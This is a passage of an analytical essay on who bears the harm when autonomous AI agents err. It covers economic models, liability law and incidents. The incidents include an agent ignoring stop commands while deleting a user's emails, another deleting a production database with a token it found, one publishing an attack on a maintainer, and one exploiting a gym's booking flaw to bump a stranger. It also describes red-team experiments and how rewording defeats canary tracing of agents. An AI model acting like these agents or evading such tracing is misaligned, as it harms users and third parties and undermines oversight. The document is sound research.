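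**An employer's customers.** Someone who lets an agent work autonomously on customers' records is in much the same position as Mill's policeman, because she has a duty to particular people, as the bookkeeper does to her clients. Customers who know that a firm uses agents, and stay because it is cheaper, have accepted some of the risk, but many don't know. A firm that harms its customers may also lose their business or have to compensate them. Any compensation it pays moves from the harm to others (h_o) to the harm to the user (h_u).

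In his reply, Mill does not say how large a risk must be to count as "definite". An agent that can send email poses some risk to everyone who has ever written to its user. If any risk were enough, hardly any delegation would be private and the objection would succeed. If only near-certain damage counted, imposing a 1% chance of $10,000 of harm on strangers would be a private matter, which is hard to accept. Estimating q·h_o makes the risk easier to compare with others that people tolerate, such as the risk from driving, but people still have to choose a threshold.

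The line matters less when the risk is the user's own. Mill thought that someone about to cross a dangerous bridge should be warned but not forcibly stopped, because only he can judge whether the crossing is worth the danger. Mill made exceptions for children and people not in their right mind. A provider follows the same principle when it warns users before an agent deletes their own files and then lets them decide.

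### Economic models of the problem

Economists have begun to model these choices, mostly for firms. In *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, Choi (2026) considers a firm that decides how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on security. Wider deployment raises output but makes a breach more likely and more damaging. Total damage is (1 + e) times the firm's own loss, so others bear e / (1 + e) of the total.

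The firm limits its deployment of AI to protect itself. It may even deploy less when AI improves, if the more capable system needs wider access than the firm can safely contain. But it does not limit deployment enough, since the level that is best for society is never higher than the level the firm chooses. In Choi's numerical illustration, a financial firm would deploy 4 units of AI if there were no risk of a breach, but the risk leads it to choose 1.84. If a third of the damage fell on outsiders, the best level for society would be 1.13 under the model's formulas.

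The firm also spends too little on securing the AI it deploys: 0.58 per unit, when 0.94 would be best for everyone. A regulator who could limit deployment but not make the firm spend more on security would therefore want deployment lower still, at 1.05. These numbers only illustrate the model, which concerns break-ins at firms rather than mistakes by a private person's agent. Still, an individual who ignores other people's losses is likewise tempted to delegate too much and take too little care over the agent's settings.

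The user is not always best placed to reduce the risk. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) studies disputes in which a user wants an AI agent to operate her account on a website and the platform objects. It compares letting the platform decide with "user control", a protected right to use the agent there. In the model, the risk to the platform and third parties depends on how much the provider invests in the agent. The user, provider and platform then divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, a standard bargaining formula that gives each party a share based on what it adds to the possible coalitions.

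Under this formula, the provider receives only a third of the benefit of reducing risk. If an extra dollar of safety work would prevent $2 of expected harm and bring no other benefit, the provider would gain about 67 cents, so it would not spend the dollar. User control does not change that fraction. Zhang and Xu conclude that user control does not generally create the best incentive to reduce risks to third parties unless something else, such as liability, payments between the parties or certification, makes up the difference.

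In the model, user control makes the provider's investment more rewarding, so the provider invests at least as much as it would if the platform decided, and the risk falls or stays the same. But the model uses a single number for work that makes the agent more capable and work that makes it safer, a limitation Zhang and Xu acknowledge. A real provider could spend the money on capability alone. Zhang and Xu favour protecting a user's right to bring an agent only if the agent meets certified standards, for example on audit records and on how much data it collects.

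Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, put more weight on the cost of checking. As agents get cheaper, firms can afford to automate many tasks whose results they can't afford to verify. Deploying agents anyway can be rational for a firm that keeps the gains while the risk spreads to others. Catalini and colleagues call this a "Trojan Horse" externality, and measure it as

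(1 − τ)·(1 − v)·L

where L is the amount of work agents do, v is the share that people reliably verify, and τ, between 0 and 1, is how closely the agents follow what people intended. With 1,000 units of work, τ at 0.9 and 60% of the work verified, the result is 40 units. The formula counts these units whoever suffers from them, so it can't reveal the spillover share. It does show why the cost of errors affects how much checking gets done. If firms had to pay for the damage, they would be willing to spend more on verification, and v would rise.

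Darapaneni and colleagues ask how much of an agent's work a person should review. Let a be the share of actions that nobody reviews, c the cost of reviewing one action, and h the expected harm from an unreviewed one. Errors can also spread, as when the purchasing agent repeated its mistake forty times, and β measures how strongly they do. The expected cost per action is

c·(1 − a) + h·a·(1 + β·a)

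When h is smaller than c, some autonomy is worthwhile. The best share to leave unreviewed is (c − h) / (2βh), or everything if that exceeds 1.

Darapaneni and colleagues don't divide the expected harm, h, between the user and others, but doing so greatly changes how many actions a user would leave unreviewed. Suppose a review costs $1, an unreviewed action does 80 cents of expected harm, and β is 1.5. Leaving about 8% of actions unreviewed minimizes the total cost to everyone. A user who bears only 30 of the 80 cents would leave 78% unreviewed. Her own cost per action would fall to 73 cents, but the cost to everyone, including her, would rise from 99 cents to $1.57.

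Darapaneni and colleagues point out that the formula leaves out benefits to other people, so it can make autonomy look worse than it is. They also note that nobody has estimated its parameters, and they call for measurements of harm per unreviewed action and of how errors spread in agents people use.

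## Who was harmed in recorded incidents and studies

Without the measurements that Darapaneni and colleagues call for, the evidence on who bears the harm comes from incidents that people chose to make public and a few studies of related questions. Several of the incident accounts come from the people involved, so they also show what the user had allowed. Judging what the user allowed takes some care, because an agent's access can let it do things its user never meant to permit.

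### Losses to the user

The clearest case of a user bearing the loss herself is Summer Yue, whose OpenClaw agent deleted more than 200 emails from her inbox (TechBriefly, 2026). The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, so she connected it to her main one. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to", according to a post that Willison (2026) quotes. The software lost this instruction when it condensed the conversation.

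In a reply that appears in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue said she had also deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's configuration files, though she might have missed something. Once the agent began deleting her emails, she told it three times to stop between 6:01 and 6:03 pm. It carried on, and she had to run to the computer it was working from.

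Yue had therefore given the agent the ability to delete email but had not meant for it to do so unasked. A read-only connection would have prevented the loss.

Her correspondents lost little, but an agent that made the same mistake in a landlord's inbox could delete repair requests from tenants who thought they had already reported the problem.

### Losses shared with customers

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's live database and the backups stored beside it in nine seconds. The company's founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

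Crane's company was using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. When a login credential did not match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, and Crane says nobody there knew that it could also delete data. The agent's written rules prohibited running irreversible commands that the user hadn't requested.

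Crane's agent, like Yue's, could do something its user had never intended. But Yue knew that her agent could delete email, whereas Crane didn't know he had given his agent permission to delete the database, so he couldn't weigh that risk.

The next day, a Saturday, rental firms no longer had any record of the drivers who arrived to collect cars. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old, so he spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Unlike the rental firms, which had chosen PocketOS as a supplier, the drivers had probably never heard of it.

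Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports for ABC News that Railway, the company hosting the database, restored it on the Sunday from a separate set of disaster backups. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said this took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in touch, and Crane agrees that the data was recovered. Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token, and an old deletion route that lacked the usual delay, which Railway has since fixed. Crane blamed mainly Cursor and Railway, and had contacted lawyers by the time he wrote his account, so neither man is a neutral witness to whose fault it was.

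The permanent loss was therefore much smaller than it first seemed. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) still lists "significant data loss", a 30-hour outage, and disruption for PocketOS and its customers. The customers mostly lost a Saturday's work, which no backup could restore.

None of these accounts includes a monetary estimate of the damage, but a rough calculation shows how small losses can add up. If PocketOS had spent 60 hours of staff time on the emergency and 50 rental firms had spent four hours each, the firms would have lost 200 of the 260 hours, or 77%, though each would have lost far less than PocketOS. If the data had been unrecoverable, PocketOS might have gone out of business, and its share of the harm would have been much larger.

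### Losses to strangers

The operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh had knowingly allowed much more than Yue or Crane. In a statement that Shambaugh republished, the operator describes telling the agent to find bugs in scientific software, fix them and submit the fixes. The operator also told it to keep a blog about its work, which the operator could read instead of receiving messages. When the agent mentioned comments on its code, the operator usually replied something like "you respond, dont ask me".

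The operator denies ordering the attack and "did not review the blog post prior to it posting". The agent's configuration file contained lines such as "Don't stand down", but no instruction to attack anyone. It forbade leaking private information and being an "asshole", and added, "Everything else is fair game." The operator had thus chosen to let the agent publish without approval, even if they had not chosen to allow this particular post.

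There is little sign that the attack harmed the operator much. They left the agent running for six days after the post appeared and came forward only anonymously. The 1,100-word post attacked Shambaugh and persuaded some of its readers. Shambaugh wrote in a follow-up post that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, generally where people had followed a link to its blog rather than to his own account.

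The technology site Ars Technica then covered the story with made-up quotations from Shambaugh that an AI tool had generated, and later withdrew the article. It's hard to say how much of this second harm to attribute to the original agent, since it also depended on the outlet's careless use of AI. Newcomers to matplotlib also had something at stake, because Shambaugh had set the coding task aside for beginners. He had spent longer writing it up than the change itself would have taken him.

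Nobody can check the operator's statement, and Shambaugh doesn't fully trust it. He estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without the operator instructing or approving it, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that there was no agent. These are one man's estimates, though he gives detailed reasons, including a 59-hour stretch of continuous activity. Shambaugh was the victim whether or not the operator directed the attack, but if the operator did, it was a deliberate wrong committed with an agent and isn't evidence about the harm from agents' errors.

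In an Australian case from August 2026, a stranger lost only a place in a queue. A man the press called Andrew, who worked for an AI company, told ABC News that booking his morning gym classes was "a chore" (quoted in Information Age). He gave the job to an OpenClaw agent running Claude. *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the agent used a flaw in the gym's software to book classes months further ahead than the gym allowed.

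Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him up. It removed the person in first place, which made Andrew third. When he told it to undo this, it could not put the person back.

Andrew gained very little. One stranger lost the top place on the list, and the two people between that stranger and Andrew presumably moved up as he did, though none of the three had made the decision. Unless somebody dropped out, Andrew could only get what he had asked for at another customer's expense, but he had not asked the agent to remove anyone.

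In response, the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber-security agency, advised individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive, and to have a person review the agents' actions, particularly where other companies' services or other users may be involved (ASD, 2026). Most people would have called booking a gym class low-risk. The advice about review would have helped Andrew more, because it depends on who else the agent can affect rather than on how serious the task seems.

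Reports from the autumn of 2026 are less specific about who was harmed and how. In September, Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT allegedly sends email to FBI without user's consent, sparking outrage online* (2026) covered a user's unconfirmed claim that ChatGPT had emailed the FBI from their Gmail account without permission. If that happened, the user might have to explain the email. An email to the police that accuses someone can harm that person far more than the sender.

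*Blindsided by AI Agents, Big Banks Scramble to Beef Up Security* (Wright, 2026) reports that in October several large US banks, including Bank of America and Wells Fargo, were rewriting their terms of service to stop agents from acting on their own in customers' accounts. Americans had downloaded one such agent, Meta's Muse, more than ten million times in its first forty days. *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts* (Bonk, 2026) cites sources at several banks who said that agents had already acted independently of customers' instructions.

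A mistaken payment would come out of the customer's account first, but the bank would have to investigate and might have to refund it. Unlike the person on the gym's waiting list, a bank can set conditions before anything goes wrong, as matplotlib's maintainers did with their rule on new code.

In mid-2026, AI models intruded on outside organisations while their developers were testing them. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models intruded on three organisations, and Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models intruded on the AI platform Hugging Face. None of these models were users' agents.

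### An experiment designed to find failures

For two weeks in February 2026, twenty AI researchers tried to mislead or break a group of OpenClaw agents that had email accounts, a shared chat server and almost unrestricted control of their own virtual machines. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira and colleagues, describes eleven case studies from the experiment.

In the first case, a researcher who did not own the agent asked it to keep a made-up password secret, and later to delete the email containing it. The agent had no tool for deleting email. After looking for alternatives, it proposed resetting its whole email account, which it called the "nuclear" option. The researcher approved this twice. The agent reset the account and lost access to its mail, but did not properly check that the secret was gone.

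The agent's owner bore that loss, although someone else had requested the action and the owner had not approved it. When strangers can talk to an agent, their decisions can harm its owner. This is the reverse of a spillover, in which the owner's decisions harm other people.

The paper's summary lists many kinds of failure, and they would hurt different people first:

| Kind of failure | Who would usually bear the first loss |
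|---|---|
| Destructive actions on the agent's own system | The owner |
| Runaway use of computing resources | The owner, who pays for them |
| A stranger taking partial control of the system | The owner, then anyone whose data it holds |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | The person whom the information concerns |
| Libel passed from one agent to another | The person libelled |
| Unsafe practices passed from one agent to another | The other agents' owners |
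| Obeying someone other than the owner | The owner or a third person, depending on the request |

Both owners and others were clearly exposed to harm, but counting the rows or the case studies would not show how often either group is harmed. Shapira and colleagues write that they did not aim to estimate how often agents fail, since one counterexample is enough to prove that a vulnerability exists. The researchers also chose what to attack. If they had spent the whole two weeks trying to extract private information, the study would have recorded more harm to non-owners, even though agents in ordinary use would be no more likely to cause it.

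The set-up was also unusual. It let untrusted people talk to the agents directly, which OpenClaw's security advice warns against, and gave the agents unrestricted use of the command line. Such an experiment would be unlikely to include someone like the gym customer, who never communicated with Andrew's agent.

One result suggests less risk, because agents can do less alone than they are permitted to. Agents with permission to work alone rarely did so and kept asking their owners for detailed instructions, even when told to act autonomously. But these were models from early 2026, and newer ones may need less prompting.

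### How often users let agents act alone

Anthropic's February 2026 study analyzed a much larger sample, consisting of millions of interactions with Claude Code and with Anthropic's models through its API. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%, according to a summary by the newsletter Resilient Cyber.

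The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anthropic interprets them as showing that trust builds steadily, but adds that manual approval was the default at the time, so some users may just have been changing the settings to suit their preferences. People who reach 750 sessions within a few months are also unusually heavy users, and those who had poor results early on may have stopped using the agent.

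A session without approvals isn't necessarily dangerous, since the user may be working in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes can do little damage. Outside a sandbox, turning off every permission prompt is unsafe in most situations, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Manual approval doesn't guarantee careful supervision either. Resilient Cyber gives an approval rate of 93%, slightly below Anthropic's later figure.

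All these session figures date from before Anthropic made auto mode the usual default, so the share of sessions that run without a person approving each action has probably risen since.

Anthropic also estimated that 73% of agent actions had some human supervision and only 0.8% were irreversible, according to gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026). However, a small share of actions can still cause most of the harm.

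Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 8 are irreversible, and each action has a 1% chance of going wrong. A reversible mistake costs $1 to fix, and an irreversible one causes $1,000 of damage. The 992 reversible actions then have an expected cost of $9.92, and the 8 irreversible ones have an expected cost of $80, so 0.8% of the actions account for 89% of the expected harm. The two groups would cause equal expected harm if an irreversible mistake cost 124 times as much as a reversible one.

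Agents also take a great many actions. At 500 a day, 0.8% comes to four irreversible actions every day for each agent.

Even an exact figure for irreversible actions would not show who is harmed. Deleting the only copy of a user's own draft and sending an email to the wrong person are both irreversible, but only the email affects somebody else. Some reversible actions also harm others, such as posting a wrong price on a shop's website that costs a few customers money before the owner corrects it.

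It is also hard to tell from an action alone whether it can be reversed. Crane's database seemed permanently lost until Railway found another backup. Removing a name from a waiting list looks easy to reverse, but Andrew's agent couldn't restore the name. The gym's staff presumably could.

### Studies that start from the user's expectations

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Microsoft and Georgia Tech, examined 163,487 posts written in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. It sorted the agent failures that users described into 23 categories, such as exceeding the authority the user gave, misreporting what the agent had done, and using up resources without making progress.

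A language model then searched all the posts and found 4,367 (2.7%) that described at least one failure. That percentage isn't a failure rate, because many posts didn't report how a task had gone and, as Mittal and colleagues point out, people tend to post about unusual or infuriating experiences. In their checks, the model was rarely wrong when it reported a failure, but it missed about a third of the failures that human readers found.

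The study's definition of failure makes it a poor guide to harm to third parties, however large the sample. Mittal and colleagues count an agent as failing when it departs from what its user expected. By this definition, an agent that sends ten thousand sales emails to people who don't want them has not failed if its user wanted them sent. Nor has one that forwards a client's private details, if the user never thinks about whether it should have. They justify relying on users partly because an agent's users "bear the consequences of its actions". That is true of Yue but not of the operator in Shambaugh's case.

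A follow-up survey of 73 experienced users suggests that even losses within this definition can go unseen. The users thought the most severe failures were also the hardest to notice. Exposure of sensitive information was the failure fewest had encountered. It may be rare, but some participants may have encountered it without knowing, because a user whose agent reveals someone else's secret suffers no immediate loss that would alert her.

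Simulations avoid this problem because the researchers can see every participant's side. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on errands in a simulated world of invented businesses and people who answer email. The agents could not reach any real person or business. Wajo, which sells an assistant called Fo, produced the study and chose the tasks, and Fo did best on them.

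Some tasks contained traps. In one kind, the user's wording suggested sending a message but did not authorise it, such as "see what Dana thinks" about a draft the user had not approved. In another, the agent could include something the user had said in private in an email that other people would read. Each trap had a matching task in which sending the message or sharing the detail was right, so an agent could not score well by refusing everything.

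Three general-purpose models with only basic instructions did something the user had not agreed to in 25% to 41% of the trap runs. OpenClaw did so in 26% and Fo in 6%. Olieslagers and colleagues read through the violations and judged that 9% to 19% of the three models' runs involved clear harm, and that none of Fo's did.

The traps were there to tempt the agents, so these rates are weak evidence of how agents behave on ordinary errands. OpenClaw also had fewer tools than Fo, so it is more informative to compare Fo with and without its guardrails. Fo tried to send much the same unrequested emails in both cases, but the guardrails held each message back until the user had answered. They also usually removed private details, such as a relative's diagnosis, before a message went out. That protects the relative as well as the user, though the test measures only the user's trust.

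This protection made Fo somewhat less convenient. Its simulated user answered 0.82 questions per run on the trust tasks, compared with 0.23 to 0.50 for the three models, and Fo went ahead slightly less often when it should have. Most of the extra questions came from the rest of Fo's design, since the figure was already 0.77 without the guardrails. If results like these held for real errands, a user could spare other people a good deal of harm with little inconvenience to herself, but the evidence so far comes from a company with a product to sell.

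### What a harmed stranger can find out

How much harm to others comes to light depends partly on whether the people affected can find out what happened. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public documents about systems that act for people, checking which controls around agents a reader could clearly identify in each. The documents were 46 research papers and 17 other sources, such as technical documentation and governance frameworks.

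| Control | Documents in which it was clearly visible, out of 63 |
|---|---|
| How the agent uses tools | 40 |
| Records of what the agent did | 37 |
| Where a person or rule can stop an action | 6 |
| Independent checking of the result | 4 |
| Repair after a wrong action | 2 |
| A route to challenge an action | 1 |

A reader could usually tell what an agent was able to do and what it recorded, but hardly ever how someone affected by it could object. Shi and DiFranzo note that an agent can affect people other than its user, as when a coding agent alters a colleague's work or a booking agent cancels another passenger's travel. Such a person may need to know only which action affected them, on whose authority the agent took it, who is responsible, and how to have it corrected, but they can't get any of this from a complete technical log on the user's machine.

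Shi and DiFranzo chose documents with enough technical detail to analyse rather than sampling at random, and they stress that a company may have controls it doesn't describe in public. So the figure of one in 63 doesn't show that only one system in 63 lets people challenge an action. The content of the public documents still matters to outsiders, however, because they can't use a procedure that nobody has told them about.

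Shambaugh learned about the agent's operator only when the operator came forward, and he still doesn't know the operator's name. The person removed from the gym's waiting list had no obvious way to learn that an agent was responsible. The public knows about that case because Andrew described it.

### What is known about the spillover share

None of these incident reports or studies measures the spillover share, the fraction of expected harm that falls on non-users. The share was close to zero in the incident with Yue's inbox, close to 100% in the attack on Shambaugh and the incident with the gym's waiting list, and somewhere in between in the PocketOS incident. Four cases are too few to estimate an average. An average over all agents would be of little use to someone making the decision anyway, because the share depends so much on whose data the agent holds and whether it can act outside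 the user's own accounts.

Counting more incidents of the same kind would not solve the problem, because harm to users and harm to others don't have the same chance of being recorded. Let s be the true spillover share, r_o the fraction of the harm to others that gets into the records, and r_u the fraction of the harm to users that does. The share in the records is then

r_o·s / (r_o·s + r_u·(1 − s))

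Suppose half of incidents harm someone other than the agent's user. If the records come from users, who report half of their own losses and a tenth of other people's, that share will appear to be 17%. If they come from newspapers that are five times as likely to cover harm to a stranger as harm to the user, it will appear to be 83%. Reddit posts probably understate the share. News stories may overstate it, because an agent attacking a stranger makes a good story, or understate it, because a stranger who never learns about the agent can't report it.

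A better measurement would start from a random sample of agent sessions, including those in which nothing seemed to go wrong. Researchers would check each session for errors and ask both the user and the people the agent had dealt with what they had lost. They would count clients and customers separately from strangers and note any compensation. The provider's logs could supply the sample, but they could not show whether an email embarrassed its recipient. To find harm to people who had no contact with the agent, researchers could survey a sample of the public, as crime surveys do because many victims never go to the police.

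To help users decide, the study would also have to separate the effect of autonomy from mistakes that happen even under supervision. A provider could do this by first giving a new default to a randomly chosen group of users and comparing harm in that group with harm among everyone else.

The sample would have to be large. If one session in 10,000 caused serious harm, a million sessions would contain about 100 such cases. If half of those mainly hurt non-users, the researchers could place the proportion between roughly 40% and 60%. But that is a proportion of cases, while the spillover share is a proportion of total damage. One deletion on the scale of PocketOS could cause more damage than the other 99 cases combined, so the researchers would also need a separate register of large incidents that records each affected group's losses.

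## How much of the harm the law returns to the user

When an AI agent harms other people, the law can shift the loss to the user by making the user compensate them. This happens only if someone traces the agent to the user, the injured person makes a claim and wins, and the user can pay.

Suppose an agent's error costs other people $8,000. If there is a 50% chance that someone traces the agent to its user, and a 40% chance that a claim then succeeds, the user can expect to pay

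$8,000 × 0.5 × 0.4 = $1,600

The people harmed bear the other $6,400. This assumes the user can pay in full. If she could pay at most $5,000, the expected payment would fall to $1,000.

The law can return little of the harm to the user even when each step is likely to succeed, because the chances multiply. If tracing the harm, winning the case and collecting the damages each worked 70% of the time, the user would pay for only about a third of the harm on average.

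A selfish user, who grants autonomy whenever it is worth more to her than her own expected loss, would add the $1,600 to what an error costs her. But her decision depends on what she thinks she will have to pay. If she has never heard of anyone suing over an agent's mistake, she may assume she will pay nothing.

Legal fees give the user another reason for caution, because she may have to pay a lawyer even if she wins. But they may also keep the injured person from suing, if a lawyer would cost more than the claim is worth. If the $8,000 loss had been spread over 100 people, each would have lost $80, and probably none of them would have gone to court.

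### Tracing an agent to its user

Tracing harm to the user is often easy. An email from her Gmail account carries her name, and the bookkeeper's clients know whom they hired. Tracing is harder when the user stays anonymous and gives the agent its own accounts, as the operator in Shambaugh's case did.

Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Owns This Agent?* that harm done by an agent is hard to trace to an account because the evidence is divided. The injured person sees what the agent did but not which account was behind it. The company hosting the model has logs that link each session to an account, but it can't tell which session caused the harm. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face detected the attack and OpenAI separately noticed odd behaviour in its own test. Nobody could attribute the attack until the two investigations connected.

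Investigators can already trace individual incidents by combining platform records, payment trails and legal orders. Chocron and colleagues think this method works but that it can't keep up with the number of incidents agents will cause. Few people would pay for such an investigation to recover $8,000.

Their shortcut is to plant a marker, which they call a canary, where the agent will read it. Suppose an agent keeps sending someone abusive messages. The recipient reports it to an authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team. That body replies to the agent with an unusual reference code, notes the time, and asks each participating model company to search the sessions active around then for the code. If the code turns up in a session, the company knows which account ran the agent. It can warn or suspend the user, or give the result to the authorised body, without revealing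 anyone else's sessions.

A code is enough when the user isn't trying to hide, as with most people whose agents make mistakes. In tests on conversations and simulated hacking exercises, the search found every code that reached the model. Some codes didn't reach it because software often strips or summarises a web page before passing it to the model.

A user who wants to hide can have software reword everything the agent reads, which destroys the code. Chocron and colleagues therefore also tested markers based on meaning or style, such as a caller's mood or the layout of a page. They planted five at a time and counted a match if the search found at least three in a conversation, or four in the other settings.

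| Setting | Marked sessions found | Found after general rewording | Found after rewording aimed at the markers | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

If 1,000 other conversations were going on at the time, a wrong-match rate of 1.5% would produce about 15 innocent matches alongside the right one. A stricter test, requiring six of nine markers, would produce only about two, but it found only 79% of the marked conversations. These matches give investigators a shortlist, and it would be unfair to make someone pay on that evidence alone.

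Hiding from tracing also makes the agent less effective. In the hacking exercises, it solved 46% of the challenges when it read the pages unaltered, but only 9% when a filter designed with knowledge of the tracing method removed possible codes. A user running an ordinary errand would have little reason to accept such a drop in performance.

The laboratory tests used synthetic conversations. The method works only if model companies cooperate, and it can't trace a model the user runs on her own hardware. The agent also has to read something the investigators control. If it posts one libel and moves on, they would have to guess where it will go next. Still, if the chance of tracing rose from 50% to 90% in the $8,000 example, the expected payment would increase from $1,600 to $2,880.

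### When the user is at fault

Even an injured person who knows who the user is usually has to show that the user did something wrong. Courts have rarely had to decide what counts as wrongdoing when the user acted through an agent. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, wrote that there was "little to no existing caselaw" on responsibility for agents (quoted in McCarthy 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

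Suppose a landlord tells her agent to chase late rent. The agent emails a tenant's employer about his arrears, which she never intended, and he loses a promotion as a result. In a negligence claim, the tenant would generally have to show that she failed to take reasonable care and that this caused harm she could have foreseen. His case would be stronger if she had ignored a provider's warning about letting the agent send email unsupervised, or if the agent had done something similar before.

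Agency law covers people who act on behalf of others, but *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) explains that software is not an agent in the legal sense. A human agent agrees to act for someone and can be liable for exceeding her authority. For example, if she is allowed to spend $100 on a delivery and spends $150, she may have to pay the extra $50 herself. An AI agent can't pay, so the loss stays with the user or falls on the person or business the agent dealt with.

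Scholars still use agency law as a guide. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) draws on two rules from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law. Under the first, a landlord who hired an outside property manager would be liable for a wrong he committed within the authority she gave him, or one she approved afterwards. His authority includes whatever he could reasonably think the job required. Collecting rent hardly requires writing to a tenant's employer, so if he did that, she might escape liability under this rule.

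The second rule would make her liable if her own carelessness in choosing, training or supervising the manager caused the harm. By analogy, a landlord who let an AI agent send email for months without reading any of it would have a weak defence, even though she had never authorised the email to the employer.

Scholars disagree about how an agent's autonomy should affect its user's liability. Kolt quotes Oliver's warning that people are less likely to be liable for agents they control less. Applied to AI, this could reward users for failing to control their agents. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, whom Kolt also cites, argue that using an AI agent instead of a human one should not reduce anyone's duty of care. A few scholars have considered holding AI agents themselves accountable, but the tenant would get no money that way unless the agent had some.

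Oliver's warning has less force under the rule on careless supervision, because if the landlord never checked what her agent was sending, that failure is the tenant's best evidence against her.

Foreseeability is also contested. Kolt doubts that it suits systems whose behaviour is hard to predict, since a user could escape liability because her agent did something bizarre. The outcome would depend largely on how broadly a court described the harm. Few landlords would predict an email to an employer, but most could predict that an agent free to send email might send something damaging.

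Careful users can leave harm uncompensated too. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Hawthorne notes that reasonable care may not eliminate the risk to third parties. Suppose care reduces the chance that a user's agent causes $8,000 of harm to others from 3% to 1%. A careful user still exposes other people to an expected loss of $80, and if negligence is the only basis for a claim, she owes them nothing. If she runs ten such agents equally carefully, the expected loss is $800 and she still owes nothing. Negligence law therefore gives her a reason to supervise each agent well, but much less reason to consider running fewer.

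Others may also share the fault with the user. The model's developer and the company that built the agent both influence what it does, and the agent may pass parts of its work to other agents. In *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, Farrar (2026) quotes Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who describes a task spread across so many thousands of subagents that nobody could easily reconstruct the chain of decisions afterward.

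A tenant who can recover his loss from the provider may not care who pays, but it matters a great deal for the landlord's decision. Compensation from the provider does not make her any more careful unless the provider passes the cost on to her.

### Whether the user can pay

A judgment against a user with little money returns little of the harm to her. If a court could take only $3,000 from her, an $8 million mistake costs her no more than an $8,000 one. So her agent's largest possible errors, which matter most to other people, influence her decision to grant it autonomy no more than fairly small ones do.

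Kolt's practical tests of who should be liable include whether an actor can prevent the harm and whether it has the resources to remedy it. An individual user can often prevent harm because she chooses the agent's permissions, but she may have too little savings to remedy it. Companies can usually pay more, but a mistake on the scale of the PocketOS deletion might still put a small one out of business, leaving its customers with a claim against an insolvent firm.

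### Paying for harm and needing permission

A user who must pay for harm her agent causes can still let it act and compensate people afterwards. If she needs someone's permission, that person can stop the agent in advance, even if it would do no harm. Permission is more useful where money can't repair the damage, as when an agent reveals a relative's illness.

Perplexity makes Comet, an AI browser that can log into a user's Amazon account, look at products and start a purchase. The customers had agreed to this, but Amazon had not. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law.

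In March 2026 a district court in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. The judge found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered customers' password-protected accounts without Amazon's authorisation, according to The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* On this view, a customer's permission is not enough to authorise access. Precedent supported Amazon, because the Ninth Circuit had held in a 2016 case about Facebook that a platform could shut out another company even though users had shared their passwords with that company, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

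The Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction on 4 August. It decided that Amazon was unlikely to win under either law, because the customer was accessing Amazon's site and Comet was only her tool. Perplexity had argued that none of its computers ever accessed Amazon's servers, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). Comet works through the customer's computer, which sends screenshots to Perplexity and receives instructions on what to do next. The result might therefore differ for an agent that logged in from its provider's servers.

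The decision was narrow. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) stresses that the ruling rests on the facts presented. The judges expressly left open whether Perplexity might be liable in other contexts, including under tort law, which covers negligence. They also noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

On 18 August, Amazon asked the court to rehear the case. Part of its argument, as MLex (2026) summarises it, was that the ruling exposed site owners and the public to agents' "rogue actions and unintended consequences", and that owners were best placed to guard against these. The Ninth Circuit refused on 10 September, leaving the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

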